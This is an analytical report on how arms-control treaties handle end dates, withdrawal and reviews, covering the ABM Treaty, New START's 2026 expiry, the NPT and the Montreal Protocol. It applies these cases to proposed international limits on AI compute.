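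The reductions are good evidence that arms control can survive a lawful withdrawal, but they do little to show that withdrawal helped. Bush announced the American cuts on 13 November 2001, a month before giving notice, and later told the Senate that he had been prepared to make them even if Russia did not. Russia's forces were shrinking regardless of the withdrawal.

Dodge also points out that the Soviet nuclear stockpile grew from about 15,000 weapons in 1972 to more than 40,000 in the mid-1980s, while the treaty was in force. Limits on defences were not enough to stop a build-up of offensive weapons. But the growth does not show how many weapons the Soviet Union would have built if it had also faced a large American defence.

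According to the Carnegie Endowment, the damage from the withdrawal came later. In a speech on 1 March 2018, Putin presented several new nuclear weapons, including a glider that manoeuvres towards its target at very high speed, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered underwater drone. He described them as a response to the American withdrawal and the missile defences that followed. Russia had first tested the glider in about 2004, two years after the treaty ended.

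Putin had reasons to blame the United States, and he gave the speech less than three weeks before a presidential election. He also claimed that the United States had rejected all of Russia's proposals for cooperation on missile defence. RFE/RL's *Putin's 'State Of The Nation' Speech*, an annotated transcript, contrasts this claim with an American ambassador's complaint that Russia had walked out of talks and turned down offers meant to build confidence.

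Putin's 2004 remarks, which he quoted in the speech, only partly support his later account. He said then that Russia needed new weapons because other countries were increasing their arms, and the quoted passage does not mention the ABM Treaty. The early test also suggests that work on the glider began before the withdrawal, since such a weapon takes years to develop. Russia may have been reacting as much to American plans for missile defence, which were public by the late 1990s, as to the end of the treaty.

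The designs of the weapons are better evidence than the speech that Russia feared missile defences. Russia already had many missiles that could reach the United States. The glider, cruise missile and underwater drone avoid the high, predictable path that American interceptors are built to hit, and a country that did not fear missile defences would have much less reason to pay for such weapons. Putin's calm in 2001 is consistent with this fear, because Sergeyev's expectation that the withdrawal would cause no problems covered only 10 to 15 years.

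The Sarmat missile, also in the speech, is more directly linked to the events of 2002. It can carry many warheads and was due to replace an ageing Soviet missile that START II would have eliminated. Russia would have needed a replacement anyway, but START II would have limited the new missile to one warhead. Even so, START II might have failed without the withdrawal. The Clinton administration had never submitted one of the 1997 agreements to the Senate, partly because it feared that opponents of the ABM Treaty would reject the agreement.

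Russia and the United States competed in types of weapon rather than in numbers. The Arms Control Association's *New Russian Weapons Raise Arms Race Fears* noted that in 2018 both countries still had similar numbers of deployed long-range nuclear weapons, within the limits of New START. Russia had signed that treaty in 2010, so the withdrawal from the ABM Treaty did not prevent a further agreement. But Putin complained in the 2018 speech that growing American defences were eroding New START's value to Russia. Without the ABM Treaty, Russia was limiting its offensive weapons while the United States faced no limit on its defences.

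China also lost some protection, although it was never a party to the treaty. Its nuclear force was much smaller than Russia's, so it had benefited from the limit on American defences. But it had no right to notice of the withdrawal and no treaty of its own to abandon in reply. It has since put multiple warheads on some of its missiles and, in 2021, tested a glider launched from orbit. The Carnegie Endowment attributes this to American missile defences, citing a US general's view that China wants weapons that survive a first strike to get through those defences. That motive is plausible, but it is an American officer's reading of Chinese intentions, and China could have had other reasons.

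## What happened when New START reached its end date?

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026 with nothing to replace it. By early December there was no public sign that either country had gone far beyond the old limits, but they were not negotiating new ones. The treaty had set equal limits for both countries, so neither needed reassurance about being kept in an inferior position. China, whose arsenal is much smaller, was never a party and refused to join talks on a successor.

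### Equal limits and a single extension

The treaty, which replaced the Moscow Treaty in 2011, covered strategic weapons, meaning those that can reach another continent. The text in NTI's *New START Treaty* allowed each side:

- 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers
- 1,550 warheads on those missiles and bombers
- 800 missile launchers and bombers in total, deployed or not

Both sides met these limits by the February 2018 deadline, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020). The treaty counted every warhead on a deployed missile, but counted each bomber as one warhead however many it could carry. It did not count warheads in storage or shorter-range nuclear weapons.

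Article XIV gave the treaty a ten-year life, which the parties could agree to extend by up to five years. It also had a withdrawal clause for extraordinary events, like the ABM Treaty's, but with three months' notice instead of six. The treaty was designed for only one extension, as CFR's *Nukes Without Limits?* (2026) explains, so once the parties had used it, they would need a new agreement to keep the limits in force.

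### The first deadline

The treaty nearly ended in February 2021. The Obama administration briefly considered seeking an extension in 2016 but did not raise it with Russia. The Trump administration held few constructive talks for three years. In late 2020 it offered a short extension if Russia accepted a freeze on warheads and new verification measures, but Russia refused, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. President Vladimir Putin's proposal for a one-year extension also failed.

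Joe Biden became president on 20 January 2021 and agreed to the full five-year extension. It took effect on 3 February, two days before the treaty would have expired. The deadline forced a decision, but the outcome depended on who was president at the time. If the treaty had entered into force three weeks earlier in 2011, it would have reached its first end date while Trump was still in office and would probably have lapsed.

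### Russia's suspension

In February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation in New START. It stopped sharing data about its forces, and the United States stopped sharing its own in response. Inspections had already stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*, Putin said Russia would return only if the United States ended its support for Ukraine and brought Britain and France into arms control talks. He later promised to keep to the treaty's numerical limits.

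Russia could have lawfully withdrawn under Article XIV with three months' notice, but that would also have freed the United States from the limits. Russia instead suspended its participation, which ended the inspections while US forces stayed capped. The United States considered the suspension a violation but did not withdraw either.

Lack of time does not explain why New START had no successor. Madhani (2023) reported in *White House wants to engage Russia on nuclear arms control post-treaty* that the United States offered in June 2023, more than two and a half years before the end date, to discuss a future framework without preconditions. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, objected that year to separating arms control from the two countries' other disputes. A longer extension would not have removed that objection while the war in Ukraine went on.

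Without inspections, the United States became less sure that Russia was complying. In its last declaration, in September 2022, Russia reported 1,549 warheads, one below the limit. The State Department later concluded that Russia had probably stayed close to the limit during much of 2024 and might have slightly exceeded it for part of the year. It had high confidence that there was no large-scale breach.

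### The final deadline

On 22 September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the treaty's main limits for a year after it expired, without inspections, if the United States did the same. Trump told a reporter that this "sounds like a good idea to me", but his government sent no formal reply. On 4 February 2026 Russia's foreign ministry said it considered both parties free of their obligations, according to Kyiv Post's *Russia Says It Is No Longer Bound by Nuclear Obligations*.

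The treaty expired the next day. Axios reported that American and Russian negotiators, in Abu Dhabi for talks on Ukraine, had discussed informally keeping to its limits for six months. The Kremlin's spokesman confirmed these discussions, but American officials did not (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). Trump called New START "badly negotiated" and asked for a new treaty that could last "long into the future".

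On 11 February the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would stay within the limits only as long as the United States did, and that the United States seemed in no hurry to exceed them. Six days later a US assistant secretary of state, Christopher Yeaw, was asked whether the two countries were quietly observing the old limits. "I know of no such agreement," he replied, according to RFE/RL's *New START*. Yeaw also rejected Putin's offer in a statement that called New START a "bad deal".

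When New START expired in 2026, only Russia announced that it would keep observing the treaty's limits. The United States and the Soviet Union had both made such an announcement when the SALT I limits on launchers expired in 1977.

### Ten months without limits

The best public estimates come from a team at the Federation of American Scientists. In *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) judged in May that Russia appeared to be staying within the old limits. But they estimate that in March Russia had about 892 warheads on land-based missiles and 704 on submarine missiles, for a total of 1,596, which is 46 above the old limit before counting any bombers. The excess is well within the uncertainty of the estimate, so it does not show that Russia broke its promise. That uncertainty shows how hard it is for outsiders to check a promise about warheads once the data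 exchanges have stopped.

The United States was further below the limit. It declared 1,419 warheads in March 2023, and *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that it had about 1,370 on missiles in February 2026. In the week after the treaty expired, the American government said it was considering a larger nuclear force, according to Semafor's *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* (2026).

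Some indirect evidence suggests that the United States had not moved far beyond New START's limits by the autumn of 2026. To comply with the treaty, the US Navy had closed four of the 24 missile tubes on each of its ballistic missile submarines. In *Fewer Boomers. Fewer Tubes. More Adversaries*, an October article in the US Naval Institute's magazine, Howard (2026) still counts 20 working tubes per submarine. But the navy could put more warheads on the missiles in those 20 tubes without anyone outside the government noticing.

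Diplomacy produced little. On 19 November Trump, Putin and President Xi Jinping of China met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they set no timetable and announced no talks on cutting weapons (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). The next day Ryabkov said there were no grounds to expect formal negotiations, either with the United States alone or with China as well (RT, *Рябков*, 2026). The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) notes that the three countries, along with Britain and France, have held a formal nuclear dialogue since 2010 without tangible results on arms control.

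Putin's offer covered one year, so Russia's promise of restraint expires in February 2027. Russia has said it will then consider whether to continue.

### How many warheads each side could add

Both countries carry fewer warheads on many of their missiles than the missiles can hold. They could therefore expand their deployed forces without building a single new missile, by "uploading" warheads from storage. The Federation of American Scientists gives these estimates:

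| | United States: warheads it could add | Russia: warheads it could add | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | up to 400 | about 400 | Several years for a full upload |
| Submarine missiles | 400–500 realistically, 800–900 at most | 200–300 | Many months |
| Bombers | up to 800 available | hundreds | Days or weeks |

The bomber figures include some weapons already in the current force, because about 300 American and 200 Russian weapons are already stored at bomber bases. The higher number for American submarines is unlikely because a submarine with fully loaded missiles could not fire only a few warheads at a single target.

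The United States has more strategic warheads to draw on than Russia. It keeps about 1,930 in reserve, although it plans to retire several hundred of them before 2030. Russia has about 810 in storage. Kristensen and colleagues repeat a 2023 estimate that Russia could increase its deployed force by up to 60 percent, but adding 810 warheads to the 1,796 they now count as deployed would increase it by only about 45 percent.

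The treaty's limit of 800 launchers was meant to make rapid expansion harder, but it did not limit stored warheads. Equal limits therefore hid a difference in how quickly each party could exceed them. Stored chips could hide a similar difference under a compute cap.

This imbalance gives Russia a reason to want the limits to continue, and its offer is consistent with that motive. But the offer also required little of Russia, which was already at the limit, had no inspectors to admit and was fighting an expensive war.

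Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators on New START, worried more about how fast Russia could add warheads than about the totals. Two days before the treaty expired, she warned the Senate Armed Services Committee that if both sides began uploading warheads, Russia could quickly move ahead while the United States was still preparing for a larger Chinese force. In her view, accepting Putin's offer would have given the United States another year to prepare without delaying any of its plans.

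### Was there a race before the end date?

The United States did most of the planning for a larger force, but there was little sign of an actual build-up. The American stockpile was about 3,700 warheads in early 2026, unchanged from a year before. The estimate for Russia rose slightly to 4,400, largely because the researchers adjusted their figure after the US military published its own.

American preparations began more than two years before the treaty ended:

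- In October 2023 a bipartisan commission set up by Congress recommended preparing to deploy more warheads.
- In June 2024 Pranay Vaddi, a senior White House official, said that the United States might need more deployed weapons in the coming years.
- In December 2024 Congress allowed the air force to restore nuclear capability to dozens of B-52 bombers once the treaty was over, though it did not require this.
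- In July 2025 Congress provided $62 million to reopen the closed submarine tubes, with work to start after 1 March 2026.

The last two measures were timed for the end date, like Japan's early design work on the battleship *Yamato*, but they were much smaller. The Congressional Budget Office expects American nuclear forces to cost $946 billion from 2025 to 2034, so $62 million is less than 0.01 percent of the total.

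Officials gave China as the main reason for wanting more weapons, and the treaty's end date determined when they could act. Austin Long, a former Pentagon official, told CFR that he favoured a modest upload because China's growing force would give the United States more targets there. Vaddi spoke more generally of the "trajectory of adversary arsenals". The pressure would have been the same under a treaty that ran until 2036, but the United States would have had to withdraw before it could exceed the limits.

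The war in Ukraine led Russia to stop exchanging data and to refuse talks on a successor treaty, but there is little evidence that it led either side to prepare extra strategic warheads. Kristensen and colleagues attribute Russia's new missiles and bombers to its wish for parity and prestige, its weaker conventional forces, and its fear of American missile defences. These programmes began decades ago and are behind schedule. Russia had planned to introduce the Sarmat missile in 2018, but the missile's first known successful test flight in four years took place in May 2026, three months after the treaty ended.

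Both countries had also designed their new forces assuming that the New START limits would last. The United States is replacing its 14 submarines, which have 20 working missile tubes each, with 12 that will have 16 each. The total will fall from 280 to 192, and the new submarines should serve for half a century. Michael Elliott, who represented the US military in the New START negotiations, told CFR that the Pentagon would not want an upload to compete with these replacement programmes for resources. That concern may explain the quiet first ten months better than any wish for restraint. It also means a race could still develop slowly. By some estimates, the United States could deploy 1,900 more weapons within a decade.

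### China outside the treaty

New START limited Russian forces but not Chinese ones. The US government estimates that China has about 600 warheads and could have 1,000 by 2030 and 1,500 by 2035, according to TWZ's *What The Sunset Of Key U.S.-Russia Nuclear Deal Could Mean*. Yeaw divided the three countries' arsenals into six blocks, one for each country's strategic weapons and one for its shorter-range weapons, and complained that the treaty covered "only two blocks out of six". The secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said that true arms control was impossible without China.

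This argument has some merit, because a limit that suits a country with one large rival may be too low if it has to deter two, and the United States could not fix that by bargaining with Russia alone. But the argument does not explain why the United States refused to keep the limits for one more year. China was not going to reach 1,000 warheads in 2026, and the United States was not ready to add many warheads to its own deployed forces. Trump said in January that he "would do a deal with Russia without the Chinese". His officials had other complaints, including Russia's large stock of shorter-range weapons and its conduct under the treaty.

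A bigger American force might also fail to solve the problem. Jane Vaynman, a former State Department adviser, asked CFR why Russia and China wouldn't increase their own numbers in response.

China has refused for years to negotiate limits on its arsenal. The day after New START expired, China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, said that his country would not join disarmament negotiations "at this stage" and that the two largest nuclear powers should make cuts first. He also urged the United States to respond positively to Russia's offer. China had an obvious interest in that, since New START limited both of the larger powers while leaving China free to expand its arsenal. This fits Helfer's point that outsiders can benefit from a treaty.

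China's position is close to that of a trailing power facing a compute cap. If it had agreed in 2026 to freeze its stockpile at 600 warheads for five years, it would have about 500 fewer in 2031 than the American projection implies. The United States would still have about 3,700.

An equal ceiling would be easier for China to accept because, at the New START level of 1,550 deployed warheads, it would probably not restrict China's numbers until after 2035. It would therefore be of little use to the United States, which wants to slow the growth of China's arsenal now. To do that, the United States would need China to accept a lower limit than the American one, and the Federation of American Scientists says it is unclear what the United States would offer in return. One possibility is limits on Golden Dome, the planned American missile defence system.

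No American offer on the public record combined a lower Chinese limit with an early end date, so China's refusal doesn't show that a sunset clause would fail to persuade it. But Chinese officials have objected over the size of the gap between the arsenals and who should cut first, and have not asked for a shorter treaty. They have also linked arms control to other disputes. In 2024 China suspended nuclear talks with the United States over arms sales to Taiwan and trade restrictions, and a sunset clause would not have prevented that.

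### Would the treaty have lasted without an end date?

Trump's government disliked New START and might have ended it anyway. In his first term, Trump withdrew from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty and the Iran nuclear deal. Russia had also given him a justification by suspending its participation.

Yet Trump did not withdraw from New START in the year between his return to office in January 2025 and its expiry. To withdraw, he would have had to give three months' notice, name the extraordinary events that justified it and take the blame for ending the last limits on the two largest nuclear arsenals. Because the treaty had an end date, he could let those limits lapse by doing nothing. He may have seen no point in leaving a treaty that was about to expire, so his inaction is weak evidence that he would have stayed in a permanent one. But the end date clearly favoured the side that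 wanted the limits to end, whereas a rule that continued them by default would have forced that side to act.

New START's end is much weaker evidence on whether such a clause would reassure an inferior party. Russia and the United States had the same ceilings and similar forces under them, and neither had accepted an inferior position in the hope of leaving it later. The equal ceilings may even have made the end calmer than it would be under an unequal treaty, because the limits had left neither country with a gap to close when they expired.

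## Can scheduled reviews correct an unequal bargain?

Reviews rarely correct an unequal treaty if the stronger side can veto every change. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, has had eleven review conferences, but its parties have never amended it. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty also had regular reviews, but each side could refuse any change. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has worked much better. Its parties can tighten limits by a vote, and developing countries received extra time and money to comply.

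### An openly unequal treaty

The NPT divides its members into two classes. The United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China had exploded nuclear devices before 1967, and the treaty does not forbid them to have nuclear weapons. Every other member promises never to acquire any and accepts inspections of its civilian nuclear industry. All members promise to negotiate in good faith on disarmament, but UNODA's text of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* sets no deadline.

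Most members without nuclear weapons wanted the nuclear powers to disarm, and did not expect to catch up with them. But Thomas Graham, who was general counsel of the US arms control agency, writes in *The Duration of the Nuclear NonProliferation Treaty* that some governments also wanted to keep the option of building nuclear weapons if the world became more dangerous.

The United States and the Soviet Union first proposed a treaty with no end date. Italy, Switzerland and West Germany objected. In October 1967 Italy suggested a fixed term that would renew automatically, except for governments that gave six months' notice. Switzerland wanted a fixed term followed by a conference on renewal. It argued that states without nuclear weapons could not commit themselves indefinitely if the nuclear powers failed to make progress on disarmament.

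A fixed end date was dangerous too because, as Graham points out, governments that knew when the treaty might end would feel pressure to be ready to acquire nuclear weapons immediately afterwards. Kissinger objected to short-term limits on missile launchers for much the same reason.

The negotiators agreed in Article VIII to hold a conference after five years to review how the treaty was working, and to let a majority of members call another every five years. In Article X, they agreed to hold a conference after 25 years, at which a majority would decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. Koremenos uses this arrangement as the main case for her model of uncertainty in *Loosening the Ties that Bind*.

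The 25-year decision was not quite a sunset clause. India and Nigeria spoke of the treaty "expiring" in 1995, but Graham argued that the conference could only choose how long to extend it, and that the treaty would continue if the conference reached no decision. As an American official, he had an interest in that reading. Every option listed in the treaty is an extension, which supports his first point, but the treaty has no provision for a deadlock.

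The five-year reviews of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty give weaker members little power to change its terms. Any amendment needs approval from a majority of all members, including all five nuclear powers and every other member then on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency. A review conference can criticise the nuclear powers, but any one of them can block a change to their obligations.

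Members struggled even to agree on criticism. Only two of the first four NPT review conferences produced a joint declaration, according to *Multilateral Diplomacy and the NPT* (Dhanapala and Rydell, 2005). Members reached one in 1985 by recording their disagreement about a ban on nuclear tests, the same issue that prevented a declaration in 1990.

### The bargain of 1995

The extension conference opened in New York on 17 April 1995, with 175 of the 178 members taking part. Jayantha Dhanapala, a Sri Lankan diplomat, presided. Members submitted three proposals:

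| Proposal | Sponsors | Next decision on the treaty's future |
|---|---|---|
| No end date (Canada) | 111 | None |
| No end date, with a list of measures to carry out (Mexico) | 1 | None |
| Successive 25-year periods (Indonesia and others) | 14 | 2020 |

Nobody formally proposed extending the NPT for a single fixed period, which would have given it a sunset clause, although Nigeria had earlier favoured a short extension. According to *After the NPT's Indefinite Extension* (Rauf and Johnson, 1995), the Indonesian plan would have renewed the treaty automatically every 25 years unless a majority decided otherwise.

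The approaching decision had already brought concessions. The United States dropped its demand for a right to leave the planned test ban after ten years. Britain and France gave up their demand to keep testing in exceptional circumstances. Six days before the conference opened, the UN Security Council adopted a resolution on protecting states without nuclear weapons from nuclear attack.

The nuclear powers and their allies also lobbied hard. Canada listed 74 governments to persuade, of which 28 were undecided and 19 were leaning against an indefinite extension. South Africa had earlier promoted a 25-year rolling extension, but according to the Acronym Institute, it switched to indefinite extension after failing to win over enough other non-aligned countries and coming under pressure from the United States and its allies. In return for its support, South Africa asked for a set of disarmament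 principles and stronger reviews, which became the basis of the final deal.

By 4 May, 90 countries, a majority of the members, had signed Canada's proposal for indefinite extension. A week later the conference adopted the extension without a vote. Malaysia's delegate objected that there was no consensus and that a secret ballot would have gone differently, according to the United Nations' *Verbatim Record of the 17th Meeting* (1995). Nigeria's delegate also thought several other states would have preferred 25-year periods in a free vote. That may be true, but the proposal would have kept its majority unless at least 22 of its 111 sponsors had abandoned it.

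The texts adopted by the 1995 NPT Review and Extension Conference included several promises to the states without nuclear weapons. Their results have been mixed:

| Promise | What followed |
|---|---|
| Finish negotiating a test ban by 1996 | Negotiators finished it in 1996, but it has never entered into force |
| Begin talks at once on banning the production of nuclear material for weapons | There is still no treaty |
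| Make systematic efforts to reduce nuclear weapons | American and Russian arsenals shrank greatly, while China's has grown |
| Hold stronger reviews, with preparatory meetings in the three years before each | Two of the six conferences since 1995 have agreed on a final document |
| Work towards a Middle East free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons | No such zone exists |

Malaysia's delegate said in 1995 that the two biggest nuclear powers had 40,000 warheads, slightly more than in 1970. By early 2026 their stockpiles had fallen to about 8,100, not counting retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. But the United States and Russia negotiated their cuts with each other and had their own reasons to make them, including the end of the Cold War and Russia's shortage of money. The reviews probably account for little of the reduction.

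### Did the weaker states give up their leverage?

States without nuclear weapons gave up a decision that had helped them win concessions, and in return received disarmament promises they could not enforce. The extension was legally binding and took effect at once, while the promises were political and would take the nuclear powers years to carry out. Iran called the extension "conditional", but Rauf and Johnson explain that breaking the promises would not undo it.

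The nuclear powers' behaviour over the next day suggests the leverage had mattered. The conference still had to agree on a declaration reviewing the past five years but failed to, mainly because of disagreements over disarmament. Rauf and Johnson write that Britain and France appeared satisfied with the extension and reluctant to compromise further. But the non-aligned countries were also angry at the pressure on them, and both groups rejected a proposal to reuse disarmament wording they had already accepted.

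The weaker states' leverage was limited even before the vote. The treaty protected them from each other as well as from new nuclear powers, so letting it end would have hurt many of them. Rauf and Johnson believe that most members supported a permanent or nearly permanent treaty for their own security. Rauf served in the Canadian delegation and had reason to stress this motive rather than the lobbying, but the large number of sponsors is consistent with his view.

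The 25-year plan would have kept some pressure on the nuclear powers at little risk to the treaty. Malaysia argued that the plan would in effect extend the treaty indefinitely while giving members a legal basis for judging the nuclear powers' performance. A decision due in 2020 might have brought another round of concessions like those of early 1995. But the nuclear powers could have ignored the threat of termination for most of the 25 years, and the threat would have been credible only if a majority of members were willing to end a treaty that most of them valued.

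Each member can still withdraw on three months' notice by citing extraordinary events. Dhanapala and Rydell warn that disappointed states might do so, but only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. A country that left in protest would alarm its neighbours and invite sanctions without forcing anyone to disarm. The 1995 decision gave states more leverage because they could bargain over it together without leaving the treaty.

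If a trailing power under a compute cap gives up an end date in return for a higher limit later, it should ask for the higher limit to be binding, or for the end date to remain until the other side has delivered.

### Why the later conferences failed

The stronger reviews worked at first. The 2000 conference agreed on 13 practical steps towards disarmament, and the 2010 conference agreed on 22 actions (Kimball and Rydell, 2020, *The NPT in 1995*). The three conferences after 2010 all ended without an agreed document.

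In 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a plan for a conference on the Middle East zone promised in 1995. In 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant. The 2026 conference ended on 22 May in a dispute between the United States and Iran. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the American delegation insisted on a sentence saying Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it and objected to the removal of a passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the document forward.

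The 2026 document would have given the weaker members little even if it had passed. Flatoff and Kimball describe the five nuclear powers working together to remove specific commitments, despite their quarrels. The deleted passages included calls for a successor to New START and for a halt to producing nuclear material for weapons, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). Negotiators also dropped a statement that indefinite extension did not imply indefinite possession of nuclear weapons, a central concern of the weaker states in 1995.

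States without nuclear weapons did win some arguments over the draft. They kept the draft's support for the test ban despite American attempts to remove it, and secured a plan for nuclear powers to discuss their national reports in person with other members at the next conference, which is not due until 2031. After the main document failed, the United States proposed adopting the section on stronger reviews separately. Russia, China and Iran blocked this, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026). China's delegate objected to choosing only part of the package.

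Consensus on the 1995 extension was easier to reach because opponents knew they would lose a vote. Review conferences can also vote, and Dhanapala and Rydell note that the non-aligned countries often had enough votes to win. But a declaration passed over the nuclear powers' objections could not have obliged those powers to disarm, so the non-aligned countries insisted on consensus. This allowed any member to block a document because of an unrelated dispute.

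### The ABM Treaty's reviews

Article XIV of the ABM Treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to review the treaty together every five years, starting in October 1977. They could discuss amendments at these reviews or in a joint commission that met between reviews. Neither had to accept any change, so a review could leave the terms unchanged even if one side thought them badly out of date.

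The treaty ended over a dispute about missile defences that the reviews had not settled. The next review was due in October 2002, four months after the United States withdrew.

The 1974 protocol made more promising use of the review years. It limited each side to one defended site but let it move its defences once between its capital and a missile field. According to NTI, a country could do this only in a review year and had to give notice. Because the parties had approved the change in advance, a country could make it without a new negotiation. Neither side used the option, but a compute treaty could include a similar one, such as letting the trailing power move to a higher limit in a review year if it had passed its inspections.

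### How the Montreal Protocol changes its limits

Developing countries in the late 1980s were closer to the position of a trailing power. They used small amounts of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the CFCs in refrigerators, but expected to use more as they grew richer. A freeze at existing levels would have restricted them much more than rich countries.

The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries time to grow before they had to cut their use of controlled chemicals. Under UNEP's *The London Amendment (1990)*, those using less than 0.3 kg of the main controlled chemicals per person each year could delay their cuts by ten years. Their use could rise in the meantime as long as it stayed below 0.3 kg, so a country using 0.1 kg per person could nearly triple its use. Later cuts would be measured from a country's average use in 1995–97, or from 0.3 kg per person if that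 was lower, rather than from its use when it joined.

The amendment also created a fund, separate from other aid, to pay developing countries' agreed extra costs of complying. If the money or technology fell short, a developing country could notify the other parties that it was unable to meet its obligations. They could not start non-compliance proceedings against it until they had met to discuss the problem. China and India, which had stayed out of the protocol in 1987, joined in 1991 and 1992.

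Members had to stop importing the main controlled chemicals from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993, which gave countries another reason to join. The protocol's success with developing countries therefore came from delay, payment and trade pressure together, and it is hard to say how much each contributed.

The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) also has a better procedure for revising limits. Article 6 requires the parties to assess the controls at least every four years, using reports from panels of scientific, technical and economic experts. Any party can then propose a change, which the secretariat must circulate six months before the meeting that will consider it.

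The parties must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority can adopt the change. Under the original rule, the majority also had to represent at least half of the members' total consumption of the chemicals, which gave the biggest users a great deal of power. The 1990 amendment instead required separate majorities of developing countries and of all other members, so either group could block a change but no single country could.

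Under the Montreal Protocol, a change to the limits on a listed chemical binds every party six months after the formal notice, without new ratification. Adding a chemical to the list is slower because it requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. The 1990 meeting in London used both methods. It adopted tighter limits on listed chemicals on 29 June, and they took effect on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990).

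The parties used the faster method again for HCFCs, which replaced CFCs in many products and do less damage to the ozone layer. A developed country's yearly ceiling was its HCFC use in 1989 plus 3.1 percent of its CFC use that year, with each chemical weighted by the damage it does. In December 1995, drawing on the expert assessments, the parties cut the 3.1 percent to 2.8 (UNEP's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*). For a country that had used 100,000 weighted tonnes of CFCs and 5,000 of HCFCs, the ceiling would have fallen from 8,100 tonnes to 7,800.

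The new limit took effect on 5 August 1996, eight months after the decision, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996). The cut was small, but no government had to send it to its parliament as a new treaty, and a government that disliked it could not reject it without leaving the protocol.

### What a compute treaty could borrow

The three treaties differ most in how their parties can change a limit and in what the weaker side can refuse to do.

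| | NPT | ABM Treaty | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the agenda | Members, through preparatory meetings and the conference president | The two governments | Members, drawing on expert assessments |
| Vote needed to change a limit | A majority of members, including all five nuclear powers, followed by ratification | Both parties | Consensus if possible, otherwise two thirds, with majorities of both developing countries and other members |
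| If talks fail | The terms continue | The terms continue | The terms continue, including cuts already scheduled |
| What the weaker side can withhold | Its continued membership; before 1995, also its vote for a long extension | Its consent to changes, or its continued membership | Its votes as a group, and some compliance if funding falls short |

The Montreal voting rule would not help China much in a treaty with only the United States. If each country were the only member of its group, requiring a majority in each group would give both countries a veto, as in the ABM Treaty. With more members, a vote could overrule one government, but neither the United States nor China seems likely to let other countries decide how much computing power it may have.

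The ozone treaty also had an easier task because its members wanted to phase out the same chemicals and argued mainly about how fast to do so and who should pay. A trailing AI power would more likely want its limit raised, and the leading power could lose part of its advantage by agreeing. Expert panels could report how much computing power each side had and how dangerous new models were, but their findings would not settle how large an advantage the leading power should keep.

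The Montreal Protocol's delayed baseline would be easier to copy. A compute treaty could let the trailing power grow for several years, then base its lasting limit on the level it had reached. The trailing power would then have a reason to buy as many chips as possible before the measurement date, so the treaty would also need a ceiling for those years, like the protocol's limit of 0.3 kg per person.

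The parties could also combine a review with a sunset clause, so that an unequal limit would end unless they renewed or replaced it. Some proposals for AI limits include reviews, but a trailing power would gain little from them without such a clause or increases agreed in advance.

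## What end dates and exit terms do proposed AI agreements contain?

Only one of three detailed proposals for limiting advanced AI would end on a set date. Finke recommends a five-year cap on training runs. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to stop anyone from building superintelligent AI, proposes a treaty of unlimited duration. Its draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario released in July 2026 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, the United States and China slow AI development until about 2040 without fixing an end date.

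A trailing power could wait for the five-year cap to end. If it left MIRI's treaty or broke off Plan A, it would lose most of its AI computing power.

| | Five-year cap | MIRI treaty | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main limit | A ceiling on the computation used to train one model | No training run above 10^24 operations | A pause in training, then a shared ceiling on AI capability that rises over time |
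| Term | Five years, with a possible two more | Unlimited | No set date, but the scenario runs to about 2040 |
| Review | A new organisation proposes conditions for raising the ceiling | A conference every three years | Continuous bargaining between governments |
| Withdrawal | Four months' notice, citing extraordinary events | Twelve months' notice, citing extraordinary events, and surrender of large chip clusters | Ending the deal leads to the destruction of most data centres |
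| After a breakdown | The ceiling lapses | Members may use force against a state that pursues superintelligence | Each side keeps a reserve of chips in the old proportions |

### A five-year cap

Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China sign, and that some countries outside the agreement keep a smaller ability to develop advanced AI. Members cannot switch off each other's chips, so they comply mainly to protect their reputations.

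The main question in the paper is what should have to happen before members raise the ceiling. Finke judges the possible conditions by four criteria, from most to least important:

- accuracy: how well the condition tracks the real danger
- sovereignty: how easily a state can get out if it changes its mind
- verifiability: how easily members can tell whether the condition holds
- precedent: how well similar terms have worked in earlier treaties

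| Condition for raising the ceiling | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| A fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
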